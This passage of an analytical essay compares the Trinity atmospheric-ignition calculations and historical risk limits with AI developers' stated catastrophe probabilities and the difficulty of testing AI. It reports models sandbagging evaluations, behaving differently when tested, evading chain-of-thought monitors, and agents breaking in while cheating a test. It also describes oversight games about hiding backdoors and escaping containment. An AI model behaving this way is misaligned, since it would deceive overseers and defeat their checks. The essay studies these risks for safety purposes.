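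Another objection is that the 10% covers everything the industry does, while a developer decides about one model at a time. This objection is fairer, because no single release has to carry the whole risk. But for every decision to stay within Compton's limit, the industry would have to divide the 10% equally among about 35,000 decisions. A few frontier AI developers releasing several models a year would make far fewer decisions than that in a decade.

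The most serious objection is that the 10% is a guess. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, aren't based on a validated model or method. Putting a number on a vague fear makes it look more rigorous than it is. Governments owe the public an explanation when they restrict what people may do, and a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide one. Harford adds that the usual way to improve forecasters, setting a deadline and checking who was right, doesn't work for predictions of human extinction.

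That is a good reason not to write a law around the figure of 10%, but it is a much weaker defence for a developer. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is below three in a million. And even if the guesses were a hundred times too high and the real figure were 0.1%, the risk would still be more than 300 times Compton's limit.

The other reason is that a stated probability, though poor evidence about AI, is good evidence about the person who states it. If the head of a company believes there is a 25% chance of things going very badly and keeps building, he has accepted that risk whether or not his belief is accurate. He may think his company makes that outcome less likely, in which case the 25% doesn't measure the risk he adds. The relevant number would then be how much his company changes the probability, which the public figures don't include.

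The factor of 33,000 compares a limit that someone may have remembered correctly with a belief that nobody can check, so it doesn't measure anything. There is still a practical difference. If Buck is right, Compton had a probability at which he would stop. The AI leaders in the table have told the public how worried they are, but in these statements they don't give a probability at which they would stop.

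### Counting the expected deaths

Multiplying a limit by the number of people at risk is one way to judge how strict the limit is. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so Compton's limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. A 10% chance of extinction today, with 8.2 billion people alive, means 820 million expected deaths.

Kent used this method to criticize the four physicists who had defended RHIC, the collider at Brookhaven, in a report for the laboratory. In the first version, they derived several upper bounds on the risk of a strangelet disaster over the collider's ten-year life. Two of these bounds were about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, which the physicists said left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such odds, and suspected that the physicists had been confused. They removed the remark from the revised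 version.

A second group, which studied the question at CERN, put an upper bound of two in 100 million on the risk and called that bound "safe and stringent". With about six billion people then alive, the bound allowed for an expected 120 deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. The CERN group also claimed that its result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But over 50 million ten-year runs, the bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth.

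Kent worked out a stricter limit from existing British rules on radioactive waste, which allowed a risk of at most about one in a million per year of an accident that would kill around five people. Destroying the Earth would kill about a billion times as many people, so a consistent policy would require the risk to be a billion times smaller, well below 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a quadrillion) per year. He then included future generations. If ten billion people at a time lived for 100 years each until the Earth became uninhabitable in a billion years, the number of lives lost would be 10¹⁷, ten million times more, which lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year.

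Kent presents the second calculation as crude and controversial, and even the first can be disputed. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Many people would agree, because two in 100 million is a tiny risk for any one person, comparable to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Kent answers that a society should mind losing everyone at least as much as losing the same number of people separately.

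The dispute over colliders hardly matters at the probabilities people state for AI, whoever is right. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, each person alive has a 10% chance of dying that way, which is alarming even without multiplying by the world's population. Kent's method matters for AI only if developers can reduce the risk to a level that an individual would ignore but a society might not.

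### Has anyone set a limit for AI?

Engineers in other fields work to numerical limits. Engels and colleagues cite American standards of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Neither number could serve as a limit on extinction, because society survives a plane crash or a damaged reactor and can investigate and do better. The standards are still evidence that a regulator can set a target before engineers know exactly how to meet it.

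The risk limits for AI are mostly proposals. In December 2023, AI Impacts looked for upper limits on extinction risk and found few attempts to set one. Its example was Aaronson's 2%, or about 160 million expected deaths, which he said he would personally accept in exchange for a very large reward. Buhl and colleagues used a much stricter limit of one in ten million per year in their sketch of a safety case, but only as an illustration.

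The capability thresholds in developers' own policies are no substitute for a probability limit, because they don't limit how likely a catastrophe may be once the stronger safeguards are in place. Nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for when models call for caution, then moved them as competition grew, according to The Business Times. Competition could lead companies to move a probability limit too. The AI Impacts survey is too old to show whether any law, technical standard or company policy of 2025 or 2026 contains such a limit.

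Kent thought people should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment. Otherwise, the scientists the laboratory happens to consult will apply their own standards, and a figure that seems fairly low may look like an excuse for a decision already made. A developer that measures its risk before deciding how much is acceptable has the same problem.

### Do the benefits justify a higher limit?

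A larger benefit can justify a larger risk. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that government agencies sometimes accept considerably higher risks for this reason. In the same interview, Amodei gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that he thinks the benefits outweigh the risks.

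Kent accepts part of this argument. RHIC might have led to a discovery that saved many lives, and a very small chance of that could outweigh an even smaller chance of disaster. But he points out that an argument from benefits can only show that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible, so anyone who makes the argument has to admit that there is a risk. AI leaders do admit this. Still, Compton's reported limit was very low even in wartime, so a large benefit doesn't by itself raise the acceptable risk to anywhere near 10%.

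A stronger version of the argument is that AI might prevent other catastrophes. Aaronson thought the AI race was about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it, perhaps more so, and concluded that research should continue "with extreme caution". If he is right, stopping would not make humanity safer.

The forecasts that Harford cites suggest how much risk from AI this could justify. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, which presumably includes AI. If AI's share were 1%, the other dangers would make up about 7.5%, and AI would offset its own risk by removing a little over an eighth of them. If AI's share were 5%, the other dangers would make up only 3.5%, and removing them all would still leave the world worse off. This comparison is generous to AI, because the forecasts concern the death of about a tenth of humanity, and wars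 and pandemics are much more likely to do that than to kill everyone.

The calculation also assumes the choice is between AI now and no AI. A developer could instead wait, and lose only the protection AI would have given in the meantime. On the same forecasts, the other dangers add about 0.15 to 0.35 percentage points of risk per year. A year's delay would therefore save lives on balance if developers used it to lower the risk from AI by more than that, provided their competitors waited too.

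## Why could physicists calculate the danger when AI developers have to test for it?

The probabilities that AI leaders state are guesses because nobody knows how to calculate them. The Manhattan Project's physicists asked whether fusing nitrogen could release energy faster than hot air loses it, and they knew enough nuclear physics to answer that without calculating a probability of disaster.

### The ignition calculation

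The fullest written answer is the report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dated August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test.

A nuclear fire spreads through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. For the gain, Konopinski and his colleagues needed this rate:

energy gained per nucleus per second = ½ × N × σv × Q

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and Q is the energy released when they fuse. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. σ is the cross-section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The larger it is, the more readily they fuse. The physicists averaged σv over the speeds nuclei have at a given temperature.

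Nobody had measured the cross-section, σ, for two nitrogen nuclei, so the physicists assumed the worst case, in which the nuclei react every time they touch. This gives a σ of about two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Experimenters who had fired neutrons at nitrogen had found peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. In a second version of the calculation, the physicists used a lower σ at low energies, because nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. For Q, the energy released, they took 17.7 MeV, the yield when the two nuclei turn into magnesium and a fast helium nucleus. An MeV is a million electron volts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature. One MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.

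Most of the energy is lost through radiation. As Wiescher and Langanke explain, the fast helium nuclei share their energy much more efficiently with other nuclei than with the far lighter electrons, so the electrons stay cooler. The electrons still pick up some heat and give it off as X-rays, which carry the energy away because air is transparent to them.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the loss divided by the gain the safety factor. If it is above 1, the fire dies out. It stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered but fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. They called this drop the "only disquieting feature" in their abstract, which is reprinted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

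The factor of 1.6 is a wider margin than it sounds, because it already includes the exaggerated cross-section and applies at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could produce that temperature, let alone throughout the ball of air, tens of metres in radius, that it would have to heat. In a region that large, the X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and take still more energy from them, an effect called Compton scattering.

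The abstract calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but on their last page the three physicists wrote only that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread. They thought some less simple kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and that even a fire that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

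The physicists had made a similar calculation before the test. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official history of Los Alamos, describes one from early in the project that used the highest cross-sections that theory allowed. At a temperature of 3 MeV, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times higher than the one needed to ignite deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that Teller wanted to use in a later bomb.

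According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer had decided in 1942 that experiments would be necessary. Physicists didn't measure nitrogen fusion until the 1950s, when they found it less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb then, so he had a motive to play up the earlier doubt, but his account still doesn't fit well with Bethe's memory of complete certainty.

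### Bethe's explanation to the public

Five months before the classified report, Bethe gave the public a simpler argument. Most of a bomb's weight is inert material, such as the firing mechanism and the neutron reflector, which also has to heat up, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there protons would take several million years to use up the carbon. Bethe estimated that this was at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion.

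When scientists asked why stars can burn if the sea can't, he answered that a star is so large that radiation takes a very long time to get out, which keeps the centre hot. A bomb would heat only a small volume of water, and radiation would carry the energy off into the cold water around it. Copying a star would mean heating an enormous volume at once, which would take far more explosive than anyone had contemplated.

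Bethe also answered the objection that the physicists were extrapolating. He wrote that they were extrapolating downwards, to energies below those of ordinary laboratory experiments, where measurements had always confirmed the theory. He would have been much more cautious about higher energies, where new phenomena "will certainly come in". At low energies the main danger was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei are unusually likely to react. He allowed for the strongest possible resonance and still found no chain reaction.

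He expected future weapons to be safe too, but said that a detailed check of each improved bomb before its test would be "absolutely essential".

### Why a calculation was enough

The physicists couldn't calculate everything about their bomb. Today I Found Out lists some of the bets they placed on the power of the Trinity explosion. Norman Ramsey chose zero, Oppenheimer 0.3 kilotons, Bethe 8, Teller 45 and Isidor Rabi, who won, 18. These people had built the device, though a betting pool isn't a scientific forecast. Hawkins and colleagues report that scientists at Los Alamos were also surprised in 1944 to find that plutonium from a reactor contained an isotope that splits spontaneously. That ruled out the plutonium gun, a design that would have fired one piece of plutonium at another.

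The Trinity physicists also had to test the bomb to find out how well it worked, but they could calculate whether it would ignite the air because answering that question required much less knowledge.

The physicists could calculate the danger because they knew the relevant laws. The calculation depends on the electrical forces between nuclei, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as among the best understood phenomena in modern physics. Theory was also successful elsewhere in the project. For example, Robert Serber's early figures for the smallest amounts of uranium and plutonium that would explode were roughly right, though partly by luck.

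The physicists also had few variables to consider. Air has a handful of ingredients in known proportions, and most of them are too stable to matter. Even so, Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report left out the neutrons from a bomb, which turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Weapons tests made so much of it that the proportion of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere doubled in the 1960s. The omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition, because the reaction uses up neutrons without making new ones and so cannot spread.

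Ignition also has a definite condition, that the gain must exceed the loss, so later physicists could work out how far the Earth is from meeting it. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb that released as much energy as 20 million megatons of TNT.

The physicists' greatest advantage in 1945 was that theory set an upper limit on what they didn't know. They had no value for σ, so they used the highest one possible, and in their calculation the fire still died out. The same method doesn't help an AI developer, because assuming the worst about an ability it hasn't measured means assuming that the model has it.

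### What training leaves unknown

A large AI model is a network containing billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. A program shows the network a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training then strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, for instance on programming tasks. Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the scoring, but nobody chooses the weights or writes down what each one is for.

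In one respect developers know more than the physicists did, because they can read every weight in a model and follow every step of its arithmetic. But they have no theory that predicts a finished model's behavior from its design and training data. They can predict fairly well how much the average error will fall when they add data and computing power, but they can't infer from that whether the next model could help someone make a weapon or would deceive the person supervising it.

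The danger from AI is also harder to calculate because a model's behaviour depends on many variables, including its instructions, the tools and other programs it can use, and what people do with its answers. There is no known point at which loss of control becomes possible. Companies can move their capability thresholds, unlike the point at which nitrogen would burn, which is fixed by physics.

AI researchers acknowledge the gap. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a joint list of research priorities, calls quantitative risk assessment for AI "an important open area of research". It came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its contributors, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hope that such assessment will reduce the need for large safety margins. A large margin is a sensible response to ignorance, and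 Konopinski's group used one. But a margin is measured from a danger point, and nobody has located that point for a general-purpose model.

### "Cannot" and "did not"

Without a theory that predicts what a model will do, a developer has to run it and see. If the model completes a dangerous task even once in a test, that is strong evidence that it can do so.

A model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence than its success. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the task badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon. Someone outside the company may later get the model to succeed. Song and colleagues note that simple features of an experiment can greatly change the results of tests of an AI system's values, and that research benchmarks don't capture the complexity of the real world. A developer that argues its model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe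 needs evidence that the model cannot do certain things, but a failed test shows only that the model did not do them under the conditions tested.

A model may also fail because it behaves differently in tests. An evaluation often contains clues that it is artificial, such as a company with three employees and a password left in plain view. Training can teach a model to behave well when those clues are present without changing what it does when they are absent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did so while trying to cheat on a test, which shows that being in a test can change what a model does, though it isn't evidence that they hid any abilities. Physicists don't have this problem with nitrogen, because its fusion rate doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

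A model is sandbagging when it hides an ability by doing badly on purpose. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Sify reports that Astra could sometimes underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The tests don't show whether Astra ever sandbags unprompted, but because it can do so when instructed, a low score is no longer enough to prove low ability.

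### Tests that models outgrow

Even an honest test has a limited range. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. Researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a task takes a human. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. For OpenAI's o3 and other leading models of the time, it was around 110 minutes.

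To place that crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but models fail fewer of the existing tasks as they improve. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still only about one in seven. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of latest results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

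If a model passes nearly every task, the tests give only a lower bound on its time horizon, which could be 20 hours or 200. To judge safety, the developer needs an upper bound on what the model can do. The Los Alamos physicists could calculate the danger at temperatures far beyond those their bomb would reach, but testers can't measure beyond their hardest tasks. They can write harder tasks, but timing an expert on a month-long one takes about a month.

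The figure doesn't describe a model's abilities in general either. A follow-up that applied the same method to other fields found similar horizons in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones on tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A developer worried about a particular danger needs tests of that danger, and those tests, too, can only measure ability up to a certain level.

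### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers have had one good way to tell whether a model failed a test because it could not do the task. Many current models write out their working in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or another program can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that the model tried and got stuck or that it decided to fail. A 2025 paper co-authored by OpenAI researchers called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

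Monitoring a model's reasoning has since become less reliable at OpenAI. In Astra's model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company reports "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models. Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths.

In its September 2026 safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, and that it takes the trend seriously. But it adds that the finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI has also seen no evidence of hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that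 the problem may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

These findings differ in strength. The testers saw the evasion happen, so it establishes an ability. They found no hidden messages, but they could also have found none if the model concealed its reasoning well. The lower rate of violations is good news about how Astra behaved in the tests, but if monitoring is worse, OpenAI is also less able to check why it behaved that way.

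Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so more of the work can take place without any written text. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Competitors may not follow, but if models' reasoning did become opaque, developers would lose a safety tool because of their own design choices, which is a different kind of problem from not having a theory.

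### The advantages of testing

AI developers can study a long series of weaker systems first, an option the Trinity physicists lacked. An atomic bomb won't explode without a minimum quantity of fuel, about 5 kilograms of plutonium inside a uranium reflector by Serber's early calculation. The physicists therefore couldn't start with a few grams and work up, and they couldn't test directly whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the air without risking igniting it.

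Later bombs did grow more powerful in steps. The Soviet Union's largest, tested in 1961, was about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity, and Wiescher and Langanke say it showed experimentally that bombs had not reached the conditions for ignition. AI developers have worked in steps from the beginning, and they evaluate each new model, much as Bethe said that every improved bomb needs its own check.

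Testing a series of models also allows forecasts, which is an advantage over a single all-or-nothing test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a developer could expect the time horizon to grow from 110 minutes to 16 hours in about 22 months, and could prepare stronger safeguards in the meantime.

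The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, though, and the same paper warned that progress may have sped up since 2024. If the doubling time were half as long, the developer would have 11 months. The trend also measures what models can do, not what they tend to do. A model too weak to mislead its testers provides little evidence about the first one that can. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol supports both the worry about extrapolating from older models and the case for testing. The new model was harder to monitor than the old one, but OpenAI found the change by testing for it.

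Developers might also get some of the missing theory from interpretability, research into what the parts of a trained network compute. Networks are easier to study than nitrogen was in 1945, because a researcher can run a model as often as necessary, change one part at a time and record everything that happens inside. Finding that a model held back in a test would be useful immediately. To do what nuclear theory did at Los Alamos, however, interpretability would have to set an upper limit on what a network can do under any instructions, including ones nobody has tried. Explaining one answer doesn't set that limit, just as knowing how one pair of nitrogen nuclei collided would not have shown that the air was safe.

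## Has anyone calculated the probability of losing control of AI?

Nobody has calculated it the way physicists calculated whether the air would burn. The most direct attempt is the 2025 paper that introduced the Compton constant (Engels et al.), which Max Tegmark wrote with three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They measured how well weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games, and worked out how to combine such results over several stages. They left estimating the constant to future work, but the press reported in May 2025 that Tegmark had found a probability of 90%.

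### What the Compton constant measures

The constant is the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI once someone has built it, so it leaves out how likely anyone is to build one. It also isn't the probability of extinction, because people could survive losing control.

The paper also describes the constant more narrowly, as the chance that one particular method of control fails once. That can differ a lot from the chance of losing control, because another safeguard might hold when the method fails. People might also lose control without any safeguard failing, by passively handing it to AI systems, which the Singapore Consensus counts as a loss of control.

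### How the model works

People can't check everything a much more capable AI does, so they might use an AI they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger AI becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to superintelligence. Researchers call this nested scalable oversight. Engels and colleagues say many leading AI companies have adopted the idea, but most arguments that it will work have been qualitative.

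To put numbers on it, the MIT group treated each stage as a game between the overseer and the stronger AI, and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

O is the overseer's rating at the game and S is the stronger AI's. The overseer wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and about one game in 11 if it is 400 points behind.

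The researchers measured a model's general ability separately from its rating at a particular game, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play properly, rise in a straight line as its general ability increases, and level off once it plays as well as the game allows. They found all three phases in a simple counting game in which the player who says "21" wins.

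The chance of succeeding at several stages in a row is the product of the chances at each stage. Three stages with a 90% chance each give a 73% chance overall. Adding stages makes each step up in ability smaller but adds more chances to fail.

Suppose the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and the job gives overseers a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. In a single stage, the gap and the advantage cancel out, so the overseer has a 50% chance of success. With two stages of 200 points, the chance is 76% at each stage and 58% overall. With four stages, it is 85% at each stage but 52% overall, so two stages are better. If the job gives overseers no advantage, a single stage is best, with a 9% chance of success.

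### The four games

The researchers had 15 language models play against each other in both roles. They used the results to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points above the first overseer, with the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | The overseer's job | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% | 48.3% |
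| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a party game | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | Contain a fictional company's AI in a simulation | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Its higher rate therefore doesn't show that Debate is much safer than the other games. As the gap in ability widens, the success rate settles at about 50% in Debate and falls towards zero in the other games. The group's forum summary says that success quickly drops to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, which is not true of Debate.

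In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, overseers gained more from extra general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code, overseers gained less, although they started with an advantage. Engels and colleagues conclude that people who design oversight should look for tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the opponent.

The success rates are extrapolations. The general ratings in the forum summary run from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points. To estimate success rates at a 400-point gap, the researchers extended their fitted straight lines and assumed that skill at the games would not level off. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and no human played, although people would presumably be the first overseers in practice.

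The researchers name other limits. They tested each stage separately and multiplied the results, but real stages might depend on one another, so errors could accumulate or cancel out. They instructed models to be deceptive, and a model that learned deception in training might behave differently. In Wargames, a third AI model narrated the story and decided who won, and the researchers warn that planning an escape or containment in the game is very different from doing it in reality.

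The biggest omission for estimating the probability of losing control is how likely an AI is to try to defeat oversight. The opponents had instructions to play against the overseer, so the results bear only on what happens if an AI does try. Suppose oversight would fail 90% of the time against an AI that tried, there were a 50% chance that it would try, and a 50% chance that no other safeguard would stop it. The probability of losing control would then be about 23%. The 90% comes from a game and the two 50% figures are invented, but an estimate would need some value for each of them.

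### Where the 90% came from

The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it* (2025) reported that Tegmark had made calculations akin to Compton's and found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article attributes this figure to Tegmark and separately describes the paper as a recommendation to calculate the Compton constant. Because the two appear close together, readers could easily assume that the paper contains the figure. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeated the figure as the result of Tegmark's calculations and joked that humanity would at least know "the exact percentage chance" of its end.

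Tegmark drew the connection himself in a 2025 debate with Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan. In the transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he says that he and his students calculated the probability of control failing, and that it fails 92% of the time "in our most optimistic scenario". That figure doesn't match the paper's results, in which oversight at a gap of 400 points fails 48.3% of the time in the most favourable game and 90.6% in the least favourable.

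The paper doesn't support a 90% probability of losing control, let alone of an existential threat. The figure may come from Backdoor Code and Wargames, where the failure rates are about that high. Tegmark could fairly say that a superintelligence would be far more than 400 points above its first overseer, so the model would predict failure rates above 90% in at least those two games, and eventually in Mafia. But that argument would rely on the games with the highest failure rates, and it would still assume that the AI tries to escape and that nothing else stops it.

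Tegmark's figure is a personal judgment, and it has a condition that the headlines left out. He told Ball that the probability of losing control was over 90% if the United States continued to let companies release AI without the kind of approval it requires for new drugs. He was "quite optimistic" overall, because he expected both the United States and China to stop companies from building a superintelligence they couldn't control. In September 2026 he told CBS News that the probability was "way above 50%" over the next few decades, given a "completely unfettered race" (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*).

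People therefore repeat the 90%, like Compton's three in a million, as the result of a calculation that nobody has published.

### Multiplying judgments

A method that does produce a number is to split the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the ones before, and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His steps, for the period up to 2070, were roughly these:

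1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power in ways that cause great harm (65%).
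5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He covers much of what the MIT games leave out, including whether anyone builds the systems and whether those systems seek power. But every input is his own judgment. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would give 12%, and lowering each by ten points would give about 2%. Few people could confidently choose between 40% and 50% for the third step.

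Breaking a question into steps can also bias the answer. Someone who won't give any step more than 80% can't get above about 26% from six steps, however worried they are. The estimate also misses any catastrophe that doesn't follow those steps. But two people who disagree can go through the steps to find where their estimates differ, which they can't do by comparing a 5% with a 90%.

### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

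Engineers use a similar method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. They start with something that might go wrong, such as a broken pipe, and draw a tree of what could happen next, which branches on whether each safeguard works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that outcome, then add up the paths that end in an accident to get the total risk. Many of the probabilities come from records of how often pumps and valves have failed.

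In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues propose a version of probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose models. Assessors work systematically through a system's abilities and the ways these could lead to harm, rate the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. They then combine the assessed risks in a report card. The procedure makes assessors less likely to overlook a way the system could cause disaster.

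But AI has no equivalent of the failure records for pumps and valves, at least for catastrophes, so assessors still have to judge how likely each one is. Bands show that uncertainty, but a developer couldn't use a wide band to show that it had met a limit as low as Compton's. Safeguards can also fail together, because a model that can deceive one monitor may be able to deceive a second one built in the same way. Multiplying the monitors' failure rates as if the failures were independent would then underestimate the risk.

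Song and colleagues list probabilistic risk assessment among several techniques that are common in other industries but not yet widely used for AI. Current AI tests also generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Insurers' methods work well for harms that are easy to express in money, but they can miss risks that arise when several things go wrong together.

### Narrower harms

Risk modellers have more evidence to use when they study smaller harms. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Barrett, Murray and colleagues, presents nine models of cyberattacks. Each estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its uncertain range, producing a range of possible harm.

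The inputs include scores on two tests of AI hacking ability, but a test score doesn't directly show how many more attacks will succeed. Barrett and colleagues got those estimates from a structured survey of human experts and from AI models simulating experts, so the output also rests on judgment. But attackers already use AI, so researchers can compare the risk models with what happens and correct them. Experiments can also replace some of the judgment. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well two groups of people do a task, one with an AI system and one without.

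None of this gives a probability of losing control of AI. A good model of ransomware might help a developer decide about a release, but it assumes that people are directing the attacks. The methods, and the lessons from using them, apply to loss of control better than the numbers do. For example, if experts turn out to be badly wrong about next year's cyberattacks, there is reason to trust them less about superintelligence.

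### Is a bad number better than none?

Tegmark thinks companies should have to calculate the probability of losing control of their AI. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told The Guardian. He hopes that a figure several companies agreed on would create the political will for global safety rules. In the debate with Ball, he said he would start with one light requirement. Before launching a system, companies would have to make a good quantitative case that it won't overthrow the US government.

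Critics of such numbers worry that people will mistake a figure from a simple model for a measurement of the world. This happened to the 90% figure, which PC Gamer reported without saying that it depended on a lack of regulation. The paper makes this mistake more likely by giving its success rates to a tenth of a percentage point, when the uncertainty about whether the games resemble real oversight is far larger.

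Ball objects that AI's effects will depend on how society responds, which is very hard to model in advance. He argues that people who try tend to overstate the harm because they imagine AI as a meteor hitting a world that does nothing about it. He put the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that", thousands of times lower than Tegmark's estimate. His argument is stronger for unemployment and elections, which he was largely talking about, than for loss of control. Society can adapt to new technology over years, but it may not get the chance if an AI takes over quickly.

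The reply to the critics is that other people can find any errors in a published calculation. Tegmark said he would love for anyone with a better idea for controlling superintelligence to publish it and face the same scrutiny. Because the researchers published their method, readers can see that Debate is close to a coin toss, that the 400-point gap goes beyond the ratings they list, and that the opponents had instructions to resist oversight. Readers can't examine Tegmark's 90% or Ball's 0.01% in the same way.

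Developers have good reason to publish their risk estimates, provided they also show how they calculated them. A percentage alone would give outsiders no way to check the reasoning behind it. An agreed percentage from several companies could be worse if they all used the same risk model, because they would share its mistakes while appearing to confirm one another. A developer could more usefully publish a narrower measurement, such as how often its monitors catch an AI model that is trying to evade them, along with how it ran the test. Anyone calculating a Compton constant will need that measurement as an input.

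Ball is closer to this position than the gap between the two probabilities suggests. He opposed a ban on superintelligence, but said he would have reacted less badly to a statement about working out which guarantees AI companies should be able to give based on tests of their models.

### The Singapore Consensus

Soon after the MIT paper appeared, Song and colleagues gave it some support. They recommend trying to quantify the chance of success for each of the most promising strategies for controlling AI, and cite the MIT group as an example. They say that the group "outlined a research program", which is accurate and a much weaker claim than the one in the press. They give no probability of their own and report that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, while others consider it likely.

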